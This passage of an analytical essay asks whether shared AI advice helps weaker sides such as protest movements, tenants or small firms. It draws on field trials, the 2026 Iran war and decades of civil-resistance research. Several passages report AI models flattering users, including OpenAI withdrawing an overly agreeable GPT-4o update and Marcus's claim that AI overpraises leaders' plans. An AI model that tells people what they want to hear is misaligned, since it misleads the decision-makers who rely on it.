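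An adviser could also tell a rigid organisation how to become less rigid. Komer published such advice in 1972, recommending that organisations choose flexible managers, reward people who adapt, and give unusual tasks to independent organisations with one person in charge. The American Interest (2006) was still drawing on his study of Vietnam when American forces were struggling with insurgents in Iraq.

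### Rulers who hear only good news

Autocrats have particular trouble finding out what is happening, because bringing them bad news can end a career. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes this problem in China, where Beijing judges local officials by how stable their areas are. This gives officials strong reasons to head off petitions and manipulate the figures. An AI adviser that relies on those figures will give bad advice, however clever it is.

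Anastasopoulos and Lian focus mainly on systems that predict who will cause trouble. Such a system needs a threshold for calling someone risky, and any threshold produces errors. Suppose a city of a million people contains 300 protest organisers. A system that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else will catch 270 organisers, but it will also flag about 10,000 other people, many of whom may become angry enough to protest. If officials raise the threshold so that the system flags 60% of organisers and 0.1% of everyone else, it will wrongly flag only about 1,000 people but miss 120 organisers instead of 30.

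They argue that China swings between the two kinds of error. Local officials enforced strict covid lockdowns for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and Beijing abruptly eased the rules on 7 December. Better AI could reduce both errors, but people adapt to surveillance by using coded language or moving to private chats. That evidence is about surveillance, though, and an adviser wouldn't need to identify every organiser to warn a ruler that lockdowns were making people angry.

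An AI adviser has no job to lose. It could compare officials' reports with electricity use, food prices or hospital admissions, and tell the ruler which provinces' officials seemed to be lying. That would help a ruler who wanted to know.

AI models can also tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it had become too agreeable. A leader who dislikes an answer can also rephrase the question until the model agrees. Users can reduce the problem by concealing which plan is their own, or by asking how an opponent would defeat it. The activists are as open to flattery as the ministry, but they have more reason to take these precautions because one serious mistake could finish them.

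### AI in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) reports about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) says the American military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the attack, even though President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with the company.

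The model worked with Maven, Palantir's targeting system. Together they suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The Post's sources said this let the military do battle planning as it fought, when such planning had previously taken weeks.

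The strategy seems to have gone less well. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of generative AI, reports the view of a diplomat from a country outside the conflict in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations, not strategy*. The diplomat thought that Iran had held out better than American planners expected, that they had been too confident its government would fall, and that its responses had surprised them. Marcus suggests three reasons why AI didn't prevent these mistakes: it lacks a robust model of the world, it performs badly in new situations, and its answers overpraise leaders' ideas.

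Marcus calls the essay a hot take, and it rests on one overheard remark. It doesn't show that anybody asked an AI whether the war would achieve its aims. But in an anecdote attached to the essay, someone asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about this just before the war, and it put the odds of replacing Iran's rulers with a government acceptable to Washington at "basically zero". If that is true, the knowledge was easy to get, and the failure looks more like the one Komer described in Vietnam than a weakness of AI.

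Even a superhuman adviser can find the best way to reach a goal only if somebody has clearly chosen one. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* describes the war's justifications as shifting and its end goals as mysterious.

AI may also make an organisation more rigid by making its usual work easier. Komer called the bombing of North Vietnam a classic case of using a capability because it was available. A system that can produce a thousand targets makes bombing more tempting, whether or not bombing will achieve anything. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* similarly warns armed forces against letting operational efficiency replace deliberate strategy.

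Approval may become the slowest step once AI speeds up planning. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the Iran war, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Faster planning doesn't shorten approval, so the same tool would help a small group more if its few leaders can agree quickly.

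### What unequal follow-through does to the odds

The one-line model can show how much rigidity matters when both sides have the same adviser. Suppose the movement is 1 unit better at strategy than the government but has a resource handicap of 2, which gives it a 27% chance of winning. The adviser is 3 units better than the government, so it is 2 units better than the movement. A side that follows 40% of the advice closes 40% of the gap between its own strategy and the adviser's.

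| Movement follows | Government follows | Strategy edge | Movement's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | No adviser | +1.0 | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 12% |
| 80% | 80% | +0.2 | 14% |
| 80% | 40% | +1.4 | 35% |
| 40% | 40% | +0.6 | 20% |
| 40% | 80% | −0.6 | 7% |

When both sides follow the advice equally, the movement loses part of its advantage, because the government had more to learn. But if the movement follows 80% of the advice and the government 40%, giving both the same advice raises the movement's chance from 27% to 35%. With the movement at 80%, its advantage grows as long as the government follows less than about 53%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much good advice real governments or movements follow. A movement that can't agree on anything could easily be the more rigid side, as in the last row.

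### AI that does the work itself

Komer's evidence concerns people who had to carry out other people's advice. AI that carries out the work itself might avoid much of the problem, because software has no career to protect and doesn't need two years of retraining. The reorganisation of 1967 created a new organisation with its own staff to do what the existing agencies wouldn't. A government might do the same with AI agents, which it could assemble much faster than Komer could recruit people.

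The armed forces are already moving in this direction. Rudaw quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying the military had gone from "identifying the target to actioning that target" in one system. It also cites a report that Maven can recommend which bombers and munitions to use, and can apply automated legal reasoning to the case for a strike. These functions would shorten the planning and some of the approval process.

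This could badly hurt underdogs that depend on a rigid opponent. In the table, the movement's chance falls from 35% to 14% when the government goes from following 40% of the advice to following 80%. The movement would gain from AI labour too, especially if it has no paid staff, but the side with more money can usually run more agents. The contest then depends partly on resources again, and AI has changed more than the advice each side gets.

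So far, though, AI in the Iran war has sped up a task the military already wanted to do. The agencies Komer described resisted tasks they didn't want, and they controlled the budgets and gave the orders. A department that can refuse advice can usually refuse to let an AI agent act on it, or can assign the agent to its favourite projects. Only someone with authority over the department can change that, which didn't happen in Vietnam until 1967.

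AI labour also can't replace people whose physical presence matters. An agent could rewrite a police force's crowd-control plan, draft the orders and rearrange the shifts overnight, but the officers facing the 300 activists in the morning would still have spent years training with batons.

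## Who gains more from the same advice: evidence from trials

Two sides could follow the same advice equally closely and still gain different amounts from it. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by giving AI assistants to some people but not others and comparing how much weak and strong performers improved. Weak performers usually gained more on narrow tasks, but in the trial closest to strategic advice, they did worse with an assistant than without one.

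### Diminishing returns and complementarity

Diminishing returns means that each extra unit of advice improves a side's strategy less than the one before. Suppose the quality of a side's strategy is the square root of the amount of expert advice it has. The 300 activists start with 1 unit of advice and the ministry, with its analysts and lawyers, starts with 16, so the quality of their strategies is 1 and 4. An AI adviser then gives each side another 9 units. The activists' quality rises to √10, or about 3.2, and the ministry's rises to √25, or 5. The activists have gained more than twice as much as the ministry, and the gap has fallen from 3 to about 1.8.

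Advice can complement resources, meaning that it is worth more to a side that has more of them. Suppose good planning raises the share of effort that is useful from 40% to 60% on both sides. A movement of 300 people gains the equivalent of 60 people, while a ministry with 30,000 staff gains the equivalent of 6,000. But the ministry still has 100 times as much useful effort as the movement, so if the contest depends on that ratio, the advice doesn't improve its chances. Its relative advantage grows only if it can use ideas that the movement can't.

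Leaders with better judgement can also gain more from advice, because they are better at telling which of ten suggested plans will work. That doesn't necessarily favour the richer side, since the leaders of a poor movement may have better judgement than those of a ministry.

### Where weaker performers gained more

The best-known evidence for a levelling effect comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents whose employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. In the version of the study published in 2025, the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15% on average, and by about 30% for newer and less skilled agents. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

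The assistant seems to have spread the experts' methods to everyone else. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers an early version of the study, less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. Experts have little to learn from an assistant that passes on what they already do. They would have more to learn from a superhuman adviser, so it might narrow the gap between less and more skilled agents by less than this assistant did.

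Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in 2023, when ChatGPT narrowed the gap between professionals doing short writing tasks. A more recent trial, *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a workplace-style business problem. AI made everyone more productive, and people with less education gained substantially more.

In tasks like these, a worker can often use the assistant's answer with few changes, and nobody is trying to make the answer fail. Better work also doesn't always bring better results. In a field experiment at Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI improved how support agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

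### An AI business adviser in Kenya

Running a small business is much less predictable than answering customers. The owner has to decide which problem to tackle and what to try with very little money, much as the leaders of a small movement do. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of AI advice for 640 such owners in Kenya, which comes closer than any other trial to testing strategic advice for people with few resources.

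The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Nine in ten made a monthly profit of about $15 to $340. About half got an AI adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered them on WhatsApp. The rest got a standard business guide, which served as a placebo because owners rarely read such guides.

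The adviser had instructions to fit its suggestions to Kenya, for example by recommending an informal savings group instead of venture capital. It answered each question with three to five practical ideas, and owners could ask for more detail on any of them. The average owner sent 17 messages and received about 24 suggestions. The researchers then asked all the owners about their revenue and profit four times over about two months.

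On average, the adviser made no measurable difference. The researchers had planned in advance to analyze businesses that started above and below the median separately. The stronger half did about 15% better with the adviser than without it, and the weaker half did about 8% worse. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker half.

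The weaker half's loss is better established than the stronger half's gain. In the appendix to the journal version, Otis and colleagues correct their results for the number of tests they ran. The corrected p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce a result, is 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

The weaker owners' questions were about as good as the stronger owners'. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar subjects and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to tell the groups apart by their questions, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

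Weaker and stronger owners differed in which suggestions they used. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Lower prices and new advertisements reduce profit unless they bring in enough customers. Stronger owners more often chose ideas that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cybercafe owner who started renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

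This explanation is less certain than the results, because the researchers looked for it after seeing them. In a February 2024 version, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the results to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks, but they later dropped that explanation. The weaker owners may also have lacked the money to try better ideas, in which case the benefit of the advice depended on resources as well as judgement. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to have mattered much, since owners who already used ChatGPT every week didn't gain measurably more than the others.

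David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice well. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a similar trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala, which could show whether the Kenyan result holds elsewhere.

A better adviser might remove much of the problem. Suppose an adviser makes ten suggestions, each of which would raise or lower an owner's profit by 5%, and the owner tries three of them. The table shows the average change in profit for three kinds of owner.

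| Good suggestions out of ten | Owner picks good ones | Owner picks at random | Owner picks bad ones first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +15% | −3% | −15% |
| 7 | +15% | +6% | −15% |
| 9 | +15% | +12% | +5% |

An owner with good judgement does 18 points better than one who picks at random if only four suggestions are good, but only 3 points better if nine are. GPT-4 was far from superhuman in 2023, so the Kenyan result may mostly show that some people are better at sifting mediocre advice. But some suggestions are bad only for a particular business, and even a superhuman adviser can't rule those out unless the owner tells it enough about the business.

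### Debates in which both students had ChatGPT

Some students in Spain, unlike the Kenyan owners, had to beat an opponent who was using the same adviser. *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports on a 2023 debating contest with 142 undergraduates. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare. The students debated one against one, so some ChatGPT users faced each other. The judges, who were debating teachers and former champions, scored recordings without knowing what the experiment was about.

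ChatGPT raised a student's chance of beating an opponent without it by 10.5 percentage points. When the opponent also had ChatGPT, the student was about as likely to win as students without it. Students with ChatGPT scored about 0.6 points higher out of 50, whether or not their opponent had it too. So when both students had help, their performance seems to have improved slightly, but their chances of winning didn't. This is what should happen if equal help cancels out, but all of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

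Students on merit scholarships scored about 12% higher with ChatGPT, while the rest scored only 1.5% higher. That comparison rests on only about 21 scholarship students, but the half of students who had done best in the first round also gained, and the other half didn't. Roldán-Monés thinks stronger students were better at getting useful material out of ChatGPT and at recognising it. If so, giving it to both students in a debate makes the stronger one more likely to win.

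On each topic, students had to argue either a position that economic evidence supported or one that it didn't. ChatGPT helped only those defending the supported position. An adviser might similarly help a movement less if its case is weak.

### Bargaining between AI agents

When AI agents bargain for people, the people don't have to decide which suggestions to follow, so their own judgement matters less. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. In two of the four runs, a coin flip decided whether a person's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

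People with the weaker model, Haiku, got worse deals. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

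Outcomes in this market depended on the quality of the agent, but neither side was richer. The evidence therefore shows that having a worse adviser than the other side can hurt you, and that you may not realise it. It doesn't show what happens to a poorer side with an equally good adviser.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) comes closer to that question by giving agents strong or weak positions in the sale of a house. A weak buyer, for example, lived in an apartment with young children, had no other house in mind and had a spouse who wanted to move immediately. The buyer hoped to pay $225,000 and could go up to $235,000. When the agents had no details about the house, some models, including GPT-4o-mini, consistently settled at about $225,000 whichever side was weaker.

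That outcome is good for a desperate buyer, but the buyer got it because the seller's agent failed to use its advantage. A better adviser would tell the seller to hold out. So agents of this kind may help weaker parties only while the agents are poor bargainers.

However, a more capable model didn't necessarily get the buyer a larger share of the profit in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where agents bargained over supplies that the buyer would resell. This was because more capable models tended to reach balanced deals. When the researchers tripled the available profit, the best model's share as a buyer stayed fairly stable.

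If advisers on both sides lean towards balanced deals, the side that usually gets less should gain. That lean seems to be a tendency of particular models rather than a result of bargaining skill. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents worked out what the other side wanted but didn't use this to get better terms. Sellers in particular tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted. An adviser like that might help the 300 activists understand the ministry but then give away too much.

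### Lawyers for tenants facing eviction

Legal help in eviction cases gives better evidence about weaker parties, because landlords usually have a lawyer and tenants usually don't. In Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, 91% of landlords have one, compared with 5% of tenants. Giving a tenant a lawyer therefore comes close to giving both sides equal expert advice. Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, ran a trial that offered free lawyers to 307 tenants, chosen by lottery, and compared them with 833 others.

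The lawyers changed the outcomes as well as the arguments tenants made in court. Courts ordered the eviction of 61% of the comparison group within 180 days, and having a lawyer reduced that share by 22.5 percentage points. It also roughly halved the amount courts ordered tenants to pay.

But most of the benefit depended on an emergency fund that paid overdue rent, which lawyers could help tenants apply to until it closed in January 2023, partway through the trial. While the fund was open, having a lawyer reduced eviction orders by about 37 percentage points. After it closed, the reduction was 8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Lawyers could still delay an eviction in the first month, but most of those tenants eventually lost.

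Rental aid and legal help are a clear example of complementarity. Caspi and Rafkin cite other research showing that rental aid alone had only a small effect on evictions, and their own results suggest that a lawyer without the aid had a small effect too. Together, the aid and a lawyer kept many people in their homes. The fund's closing date wasn't random, so something else might have changed at the same time, but the researchers looked for other explanations and found no evidence of any.

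Tenants wanted lawyers even when the lawyers did little to prevent evictions. After the fund closed, 42% of tenants in a survey with real stakes preferred a lawyer to $1,000 in cash, although hiring one cost about $250 to $350. Many said a lawyer would reduce their stress. A movement may value an adviser for similar reasons, so its members' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the advice is helping them win.

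Trials elsewhere had mixed results. In an earlier trial in New York City's housing court, 22% of tenants with lawyers had final judgments against them, compared with 51% of tenants without. New York's laws protect tenants more than Tennessee's do, which may have given the lawyers more legal arguments to use. A Massachusetts trial compared full representation with more limited help from a lawyer in 184 cases. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the offer of full representation didn't improve tenants' outcomes, perhaps because the lawyers avoided confrontation.

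Legal help most resembles an AI adviser's when someone helps a tenant write a document and the tenant then goes to court alone. LegalAidResearch summarises a California study of tenants who had help drafting their reply to the landlord's claim. The help had no measurable effect on how their cases ended, but the study wasn't randomised, so the tenants who sought help may have had harder cases.

### People who sue without a lawyer

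Anyone can now get that kind of drafting help from AI. Many more people now sue without a lawyer in American federal courts, usually against opponents who have one. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that the share of civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, stayed at about 11% for two decades and then reached 16.8% in 2025. An AI detector flagged 1% of a sample of complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026.

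The results of self-represented cases have hardly changed since AI tools spread. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before and about 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and self-represented people still win fewer than 1% of their cases.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared two groups of complaints filed without a lawyer since ChatGPT appeared: those that looked AI-written and those that didn't. The AI-style complaints contained many more legal citations, but judges dismissed 61.1% of those cases, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs were no more likely to win.

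AI may have encouraged people with weak claims to sue without making anyone's case worse. Plaintiffs with AI-style complaints were more likely to be suing for the first time. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that court data can't even prove that AI caused the rise in cases. Some people have used AI and won, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, but nobody keeps count of them. Others have got into trouble for citing cases a chatbot made up.

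More people may be getting something out of the courts, even if each person's chances are unchanged. Cohen-Sasson found that the number of cases filed without a lawyer rose from about 4,150 to 6,420 per quarter. If 20% of the earlier cases and 23% of the later ones settled, settlements would have risen from about 830 to 1,480. Dismissals would also have risen, from about 2,490 to 4,050, and many of the people whose cases were dismissed paid a $405 filing fee and got nothing.

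There is a similar difference in business between entering a contest and winning it. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, found that ChatGPT's release led to many more new small firms, and fewer new large ones, in parts of China with more AI expertise. But according to *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026), AI has mainly brought in people who start businesses alone, and teams still produce the most successful businesses. AI advice could likewise lead to more campaigns, which the internet has already made easier to start, without making each one more likely to succeed.

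### What carries over to power struggles

A support agent can improve without hurting colleagues, but a side in a power struggle benefits only if it improves more than its opponent. Suppose two firms compete for the same customers and the stronger one sells twice as much. If advice worked as it did for the Kenyan businesses, raising the stronger firm's sales by 15% and cutting the weaker one's by 10%, the ratio of their sales would rise from 2 to about 2.6. If it worked as it did for the support agents, raising the weaker firm's sales by 30% and leaving the stronger one's unchanged, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. If both gained 15%, the ratio would stay at 2.

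But the stronger businesses in Kenya aren't a good stand-in for governments. Nearly all the businesses were tiny, and the stronger ones differed from the rest mainly in how well they were already doing, so they were more like well-run movements than ministries. The result suggests AI advice would widen the gap between well-led and badly led movements, but it is much weaker evidence about the gap between movements and governments. The same advice that helps a shrewd group of activists could hurt a ministry that falls for every plausible plan.

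Movements, like businesses, probably also need to choose between suggestions. For a movement, the obvious suggestion might be to call another march, as a business's might be to cut prices, and it is sometimes wrong. The choice is also harder for a movement than for a car-wash owner, because an opponent can prepare for the obvious suggestion.

The Memphis result suggests that advice helps a weak side most when it leads to resources. The rental fund existed whether or not a tenant had a lawyer, but having a lawyer made a tenant about 24 percentage points more likely to get money from it. An adviser could similarly help the activists find a union with a strike fund or a foundation that pays legal costs. If no such help exists, or if the government can cut it off, good advice may only delay defeat, as it did for tenants after the fund closed.

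Court cases differ from most power struggles because a judge decides who wins, and the judge has to apply the law even when it favours the poorer side. American judges also have to be generous when they read complaints from people without lawyers. A movement facing a government that controls the courts has no such protection, so the advice it receives might achieve less than a lawyer's did in New York.

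In other ways a movement has more freedom than a tenant, who has to answer the landlord's claim in the landlord's chosen court by a fixed date. Activists can choose what to demand, from whom and when. None of these trials gave the weaker party that much choice, so they may understate how much a good strategist could help it.

The bargaining results apply best to disputes that both sides would rather settle. If a strike costs the port $2 million a week and the dockworkers their wages, two good advisers might find a deal that leaves both better off. They can't do that when the dispute is over who governs, unless the sides are willing to share power. The postponed election falls between these cases. The government could agree to a later date in return for an end to the protests, but it can't hold the election and be certain of staying in office.

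## What happened when strategic knowledge spread to both sides

The trials of AI advice lasted weeks or months, which gave opponents little time to adapt. Two older cases cover decades. In one, protesters and the governments they opposed studied the same ideas about how unarmed people can remove a ruler. In the other, rich and poor baseball teams learned the same way of finding underpaid players. Protest movements began to win less often, but there is no sign that money came to matter more in baseball.

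### A handbook anyone could read

The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that rulers depend on other people's obedience. They need police to make arrests, clerks to collect taxes and drivers to deliver fuel, so they can't govern if enough of these people refuse. In 1973 Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, from mock funerals to general strikes. In 1993 he wrote a short handbook for Burmese dissidents, *From Dictatorship to Democracy*. In it he advised movements to work out which groups kept the ruler in power, plan how to win them over, and avoid violence because dictators are usually better at it.

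Activists translated the handbook into dozens of languages. The Serbian student movement Otpor drew on Sharp's ideas in the campaign that brought down President Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Some of its members later founded CANVAS, a group in Belgrade that trains activists from other countries. CNCR, which runs an online library on civil resistance, now has material in languages as small as Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives.

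Activists also taught each other in person. *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2021) describes a 1999 seminar in Bratislava where Slovak organisers explained to 35 people from countries including Serbia, Ukraine and Belarus how they had drawn citizens into politics. Protesters in Serbia removed Milošević the next year, and protesters in Ukraine overturned a rigged election in 2004, but Belarus's president stayed in power through large protests in 2006 and 2020.

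### How governments responded

Officials could read the same handbook and watch the same revolutions. Many governments now use what researchers call smart repression, which weakens a movement without the public violence that brings more people onto the streets. Albany's police chief used an early form of it when he made his mass arrests quietly. Peace Science Digest's *Nonviolent Resistance and Government Repression* reproduces Erica Chenoweth's 2017 list of such methods, which includes buying the loyalty of the ruler's inner circle, planting agents provocateurs, burdening civic groups with paperwork and costs, and blaming protests on foreigners. Review of Democracy's *Outpaced by Autocrats?* (2026), a podcast with leaders of CANVAS and of the institute that Sharp founded, adds tax investigations and laws against "foreign agents".

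Chenoweth told Nicholasen, in *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, that in 2011 Sudan's security services allegedly created a Facebook event for an uprising, with artwork that looked as if a young activist had made it. About 17,000 people said they would come. Officers arrested some of those who came and tortured a few for their passwords, which led them to others.

Governments also help each other. According to Chenoweth and Stephan, Iran and Russia strengthened Syria's security services against the uprising that began in 2011. Russia passed a foreign-agent law in 2012, and Georgia and Kyrgyzstan passed similar ones in 2024.

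Governments still use lethal violence. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have faced it, compared with 80% of earlier ones. Bribery, infiltration and censorship are much older than Sharp's handbook, so a government that uses them hasn't necessarily learned anything from recent revolutions.

### Success rates since the 1940s

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win independence. About half were armed. A campaign counted as a success if its own efforts achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Among campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the armed ones, but the nonviolent rate changed a lot over time.

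| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1940s, from 1945 | 21% |
| 1960s to 1980s | more than 40% |
| 1990s | 65% |
| 2000s | more than 40% |
| 2010s | less than 34% |

The figure for the 1940s comes from Holmberg (2023), in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, who took it from Chenoweth's article.

The rate was already above 40% in the 1960s, before Sharp published his list, so his work can't explain the first part of the rise. The 1990s were exceptional because the Soviet Union had collapsed and could no longer support friendly governments. Some of the later fall may therefore be a return to normal, but not all of it can be, because the rate in the 2010s was lower than in any of the previous five decades.

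The rate for the 2010s may also change, because 15 nonviolent campaigns began in 2019 and 24 older ones were still going at the end of that year.

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, puts the failure rate much higher, at about 90% for mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. A movement can remove a ruler without getting a democracy. Egyptians forced out President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, for example, but the army took power again two years later.

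### The uprisings of 2024 to 2026

Young people have since led a wave of protests, mainly against corruption, inequality and failing public services. In Bangladesh in 2024, the government killed hundreds of protesters, and the outrage forced the prime minister to flee the country. Waging Nonviolence's *How Gen Z movements around the globe shared tactics and challenges* (2026) lists 11 countries that had such protests in 2025. National leaders lost office in Nepal, Madagascar and Peru. CIVICUS's *Gen Z protests* reports that Bulgaria's government also quit. Adding Bulgaria brings the total to four out of 12 countries, or a third.

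That is close to Chenoweth's rate for the 2010s, but the comparison is rough because many of these protesters weren't trying to remove anyone. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, note that Moroccans wanted better health care and schools. Some of the victories also didn't fit the usual model of civil resistance. In Nepal, rioters overtook a peaceful march, and a crowd burned down the parliament the next day. In Madagascar, the protests led to a military government.

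The loyalty of the security forces seems to have mattered a lot. Toto and Gutheil (2026), in *Youth movements*, say that Madagascar's government fell because of both youth protests and defections by soldiers. In Tanzania, the security forces stayed loyal and killed more than a thousand people. *Why do some Gen Z protests succeed and others fail* (2025) finds the same pattern across several countries. Sharp had advised movements to win over the people a ruler depends on, but soldiers can also change sides for their own reasons.

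Serbia is an especially useful case because both sides knew the strategy well. Students began protesting after part of a railway station collapsed in November 2024, killing more than a dozen people. They blamed the collapse on corruption. President Aleksandar Vučić had been Milošević's information minister, so he had watched Otpor's campaign from inside the government. The students kept going for two years and, according to a November 2026 Review of Democracy podcast, had recently won a parliamentary majority. A government that knows the method can still lose, at least where it has to hold elections.

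### Why movements have won less often

Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) argue in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* that governments modernised their repression while movements reduced Sharp's strategy to street protest. They think the theory is still sound and movements need to catch up. Both work for organisations that teach the theory, so they may be inclined to defend it.

Chenoweth accepts that governments may have learned to anticipate protests, but finds changes within the movements a more convincing explanation. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Campaigns also relied more on marches, which are easy to organise, and less on general strikes, which hurt a government more. Many organised online and then found it hard to plan or negotiate, as Tufekci also argues. The share of campaigns with some violence on their fringes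 rose from about a third to more than half. Such violence gives a government an excuse for a crackdown and makes soldiers less likely to refuse orders.

Violence at the fringes of campaigns probably explains only a small part of the fall in their success rate. Suppose it cuts a campaign's chance of success from 50% to 25%. If the share of campaigns with fringe violence rose from a third to a half, the average success rate would fall by only about 4 points, from about 42% to 37.5%.

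Holmberg, a graduate student at the time, examined the decline by comparing campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013. The later movements were worse at mobilising people and at using leverage, their ability to withhold something the government needs. This supports Chenoweth's account, but the data end only a few years into the decline.

Governments try to cause these weaknesses. Infiltrators provoke violence, surveillance makes planning dangerous, and a movement may rely on marches because the government has broken the unions that could have called a strike. Movements may therefore be smaller and more violent partly because of what governments learned.

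The success rate could also have fallen simply because more groups tried, as happened with marches once the internet made them easier to organise. The number of new nonviolent campaigns rose from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s. If 60 of those 96 were as good as earlier campaigns and won 45% of the time, while the other 36 came from inexperienced groups and won 15%, the overall rate would be 34%.

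Tougher surviving governments could have the same effect. Suppose half of all dictatorships are fragile and lose to 70% of campaigns, while the other half are tough and lose to 20%. If each faces one campaign, 45% fall. The survivors are mostly tough, so a second round of campaigns brings down only 34% of them. Success rates alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

Chenoweth is sceptical that governments have become tougher, because observers tend to call a regime unshakeable until it falls and weak afterwards. For example, Chenoweth and Stephan describe how Omar al-Bashir's forces crushed protests in Sudan between 2011 and 2013. One activist thought the movement failed because it tried to copy the Arab Spring without a long-term strategy. In 2018 and 2019 a coalition of professional associations, unions, women's groups and opposition parties organised demonstrations,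 a sit-in outside the military headquarters and a general strike, and the army removed al-Bashir. He had eight more years of experience by then, but the movement was much better organised. A sharp rise in bread prices also helped bring people out. But the army seized full power in 2021, and civil war followed in 2023.

Armed campaigns also became less successful, which counts against the idea that governments simply learned to counter Sharp's handbook. Since 2010, 8% of armed campaigns have succeeded, compared with 26% for the whole period since 1900. That is a fall of about 1.4 in log-odds, twice the fall of 0.7 for nonviolent campaigns, whose success rate went from 51% to 34%. Better surveillance or stronger foreign allies might have helped governments against both kinds of campaign.

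But a single shared cause doesn't fit the timing. Armed campaigns have been doing worse since the 1970s, when nonviolent ones were still doing well. After the Cold War, rebels lost much of the money and weapons superpowers had given them, a loss that mattered less to unarmed movements. And as more groups chose nonviolence, those that still took up arms may have been the ones with the worst prospects.

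Governments' learning probably explains some of the fall in nonviolent success, but nobody has shown how much. In the one-line model, the cleverer underdog loses an edge of 1 when both sides get equal advice. Movements would have lost less than that even if governments' learning explained the whole fall of 0.7, but the fall is about 1.3 when measured from the 1990s peak of 65%. Chenoweth, who is writing a book about the decline, still calls it puzzling.

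### Whether training helped

If weak sides mainly lack good strategy, training activists should help them. Chenoweth and Stephan collected 25,265 publicly reported instances of outside support, mostly linked to campaigns between 2000 and 2013. More than 80% were financial and only 109 were training, but training was the only kind of support consistently associated with better results in the 68 campaigns they analysed.

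Campaigns whose activists had received more training in the previous five years drew larger crowds, suffered fewer deaths and had less violence on their fringes. Members of the security forces were also more likely to defect. Campaigns that received training during their peak were more likely to succeed. Movements that were given money directly drew smaller crowds, but the money had few other clear effects.

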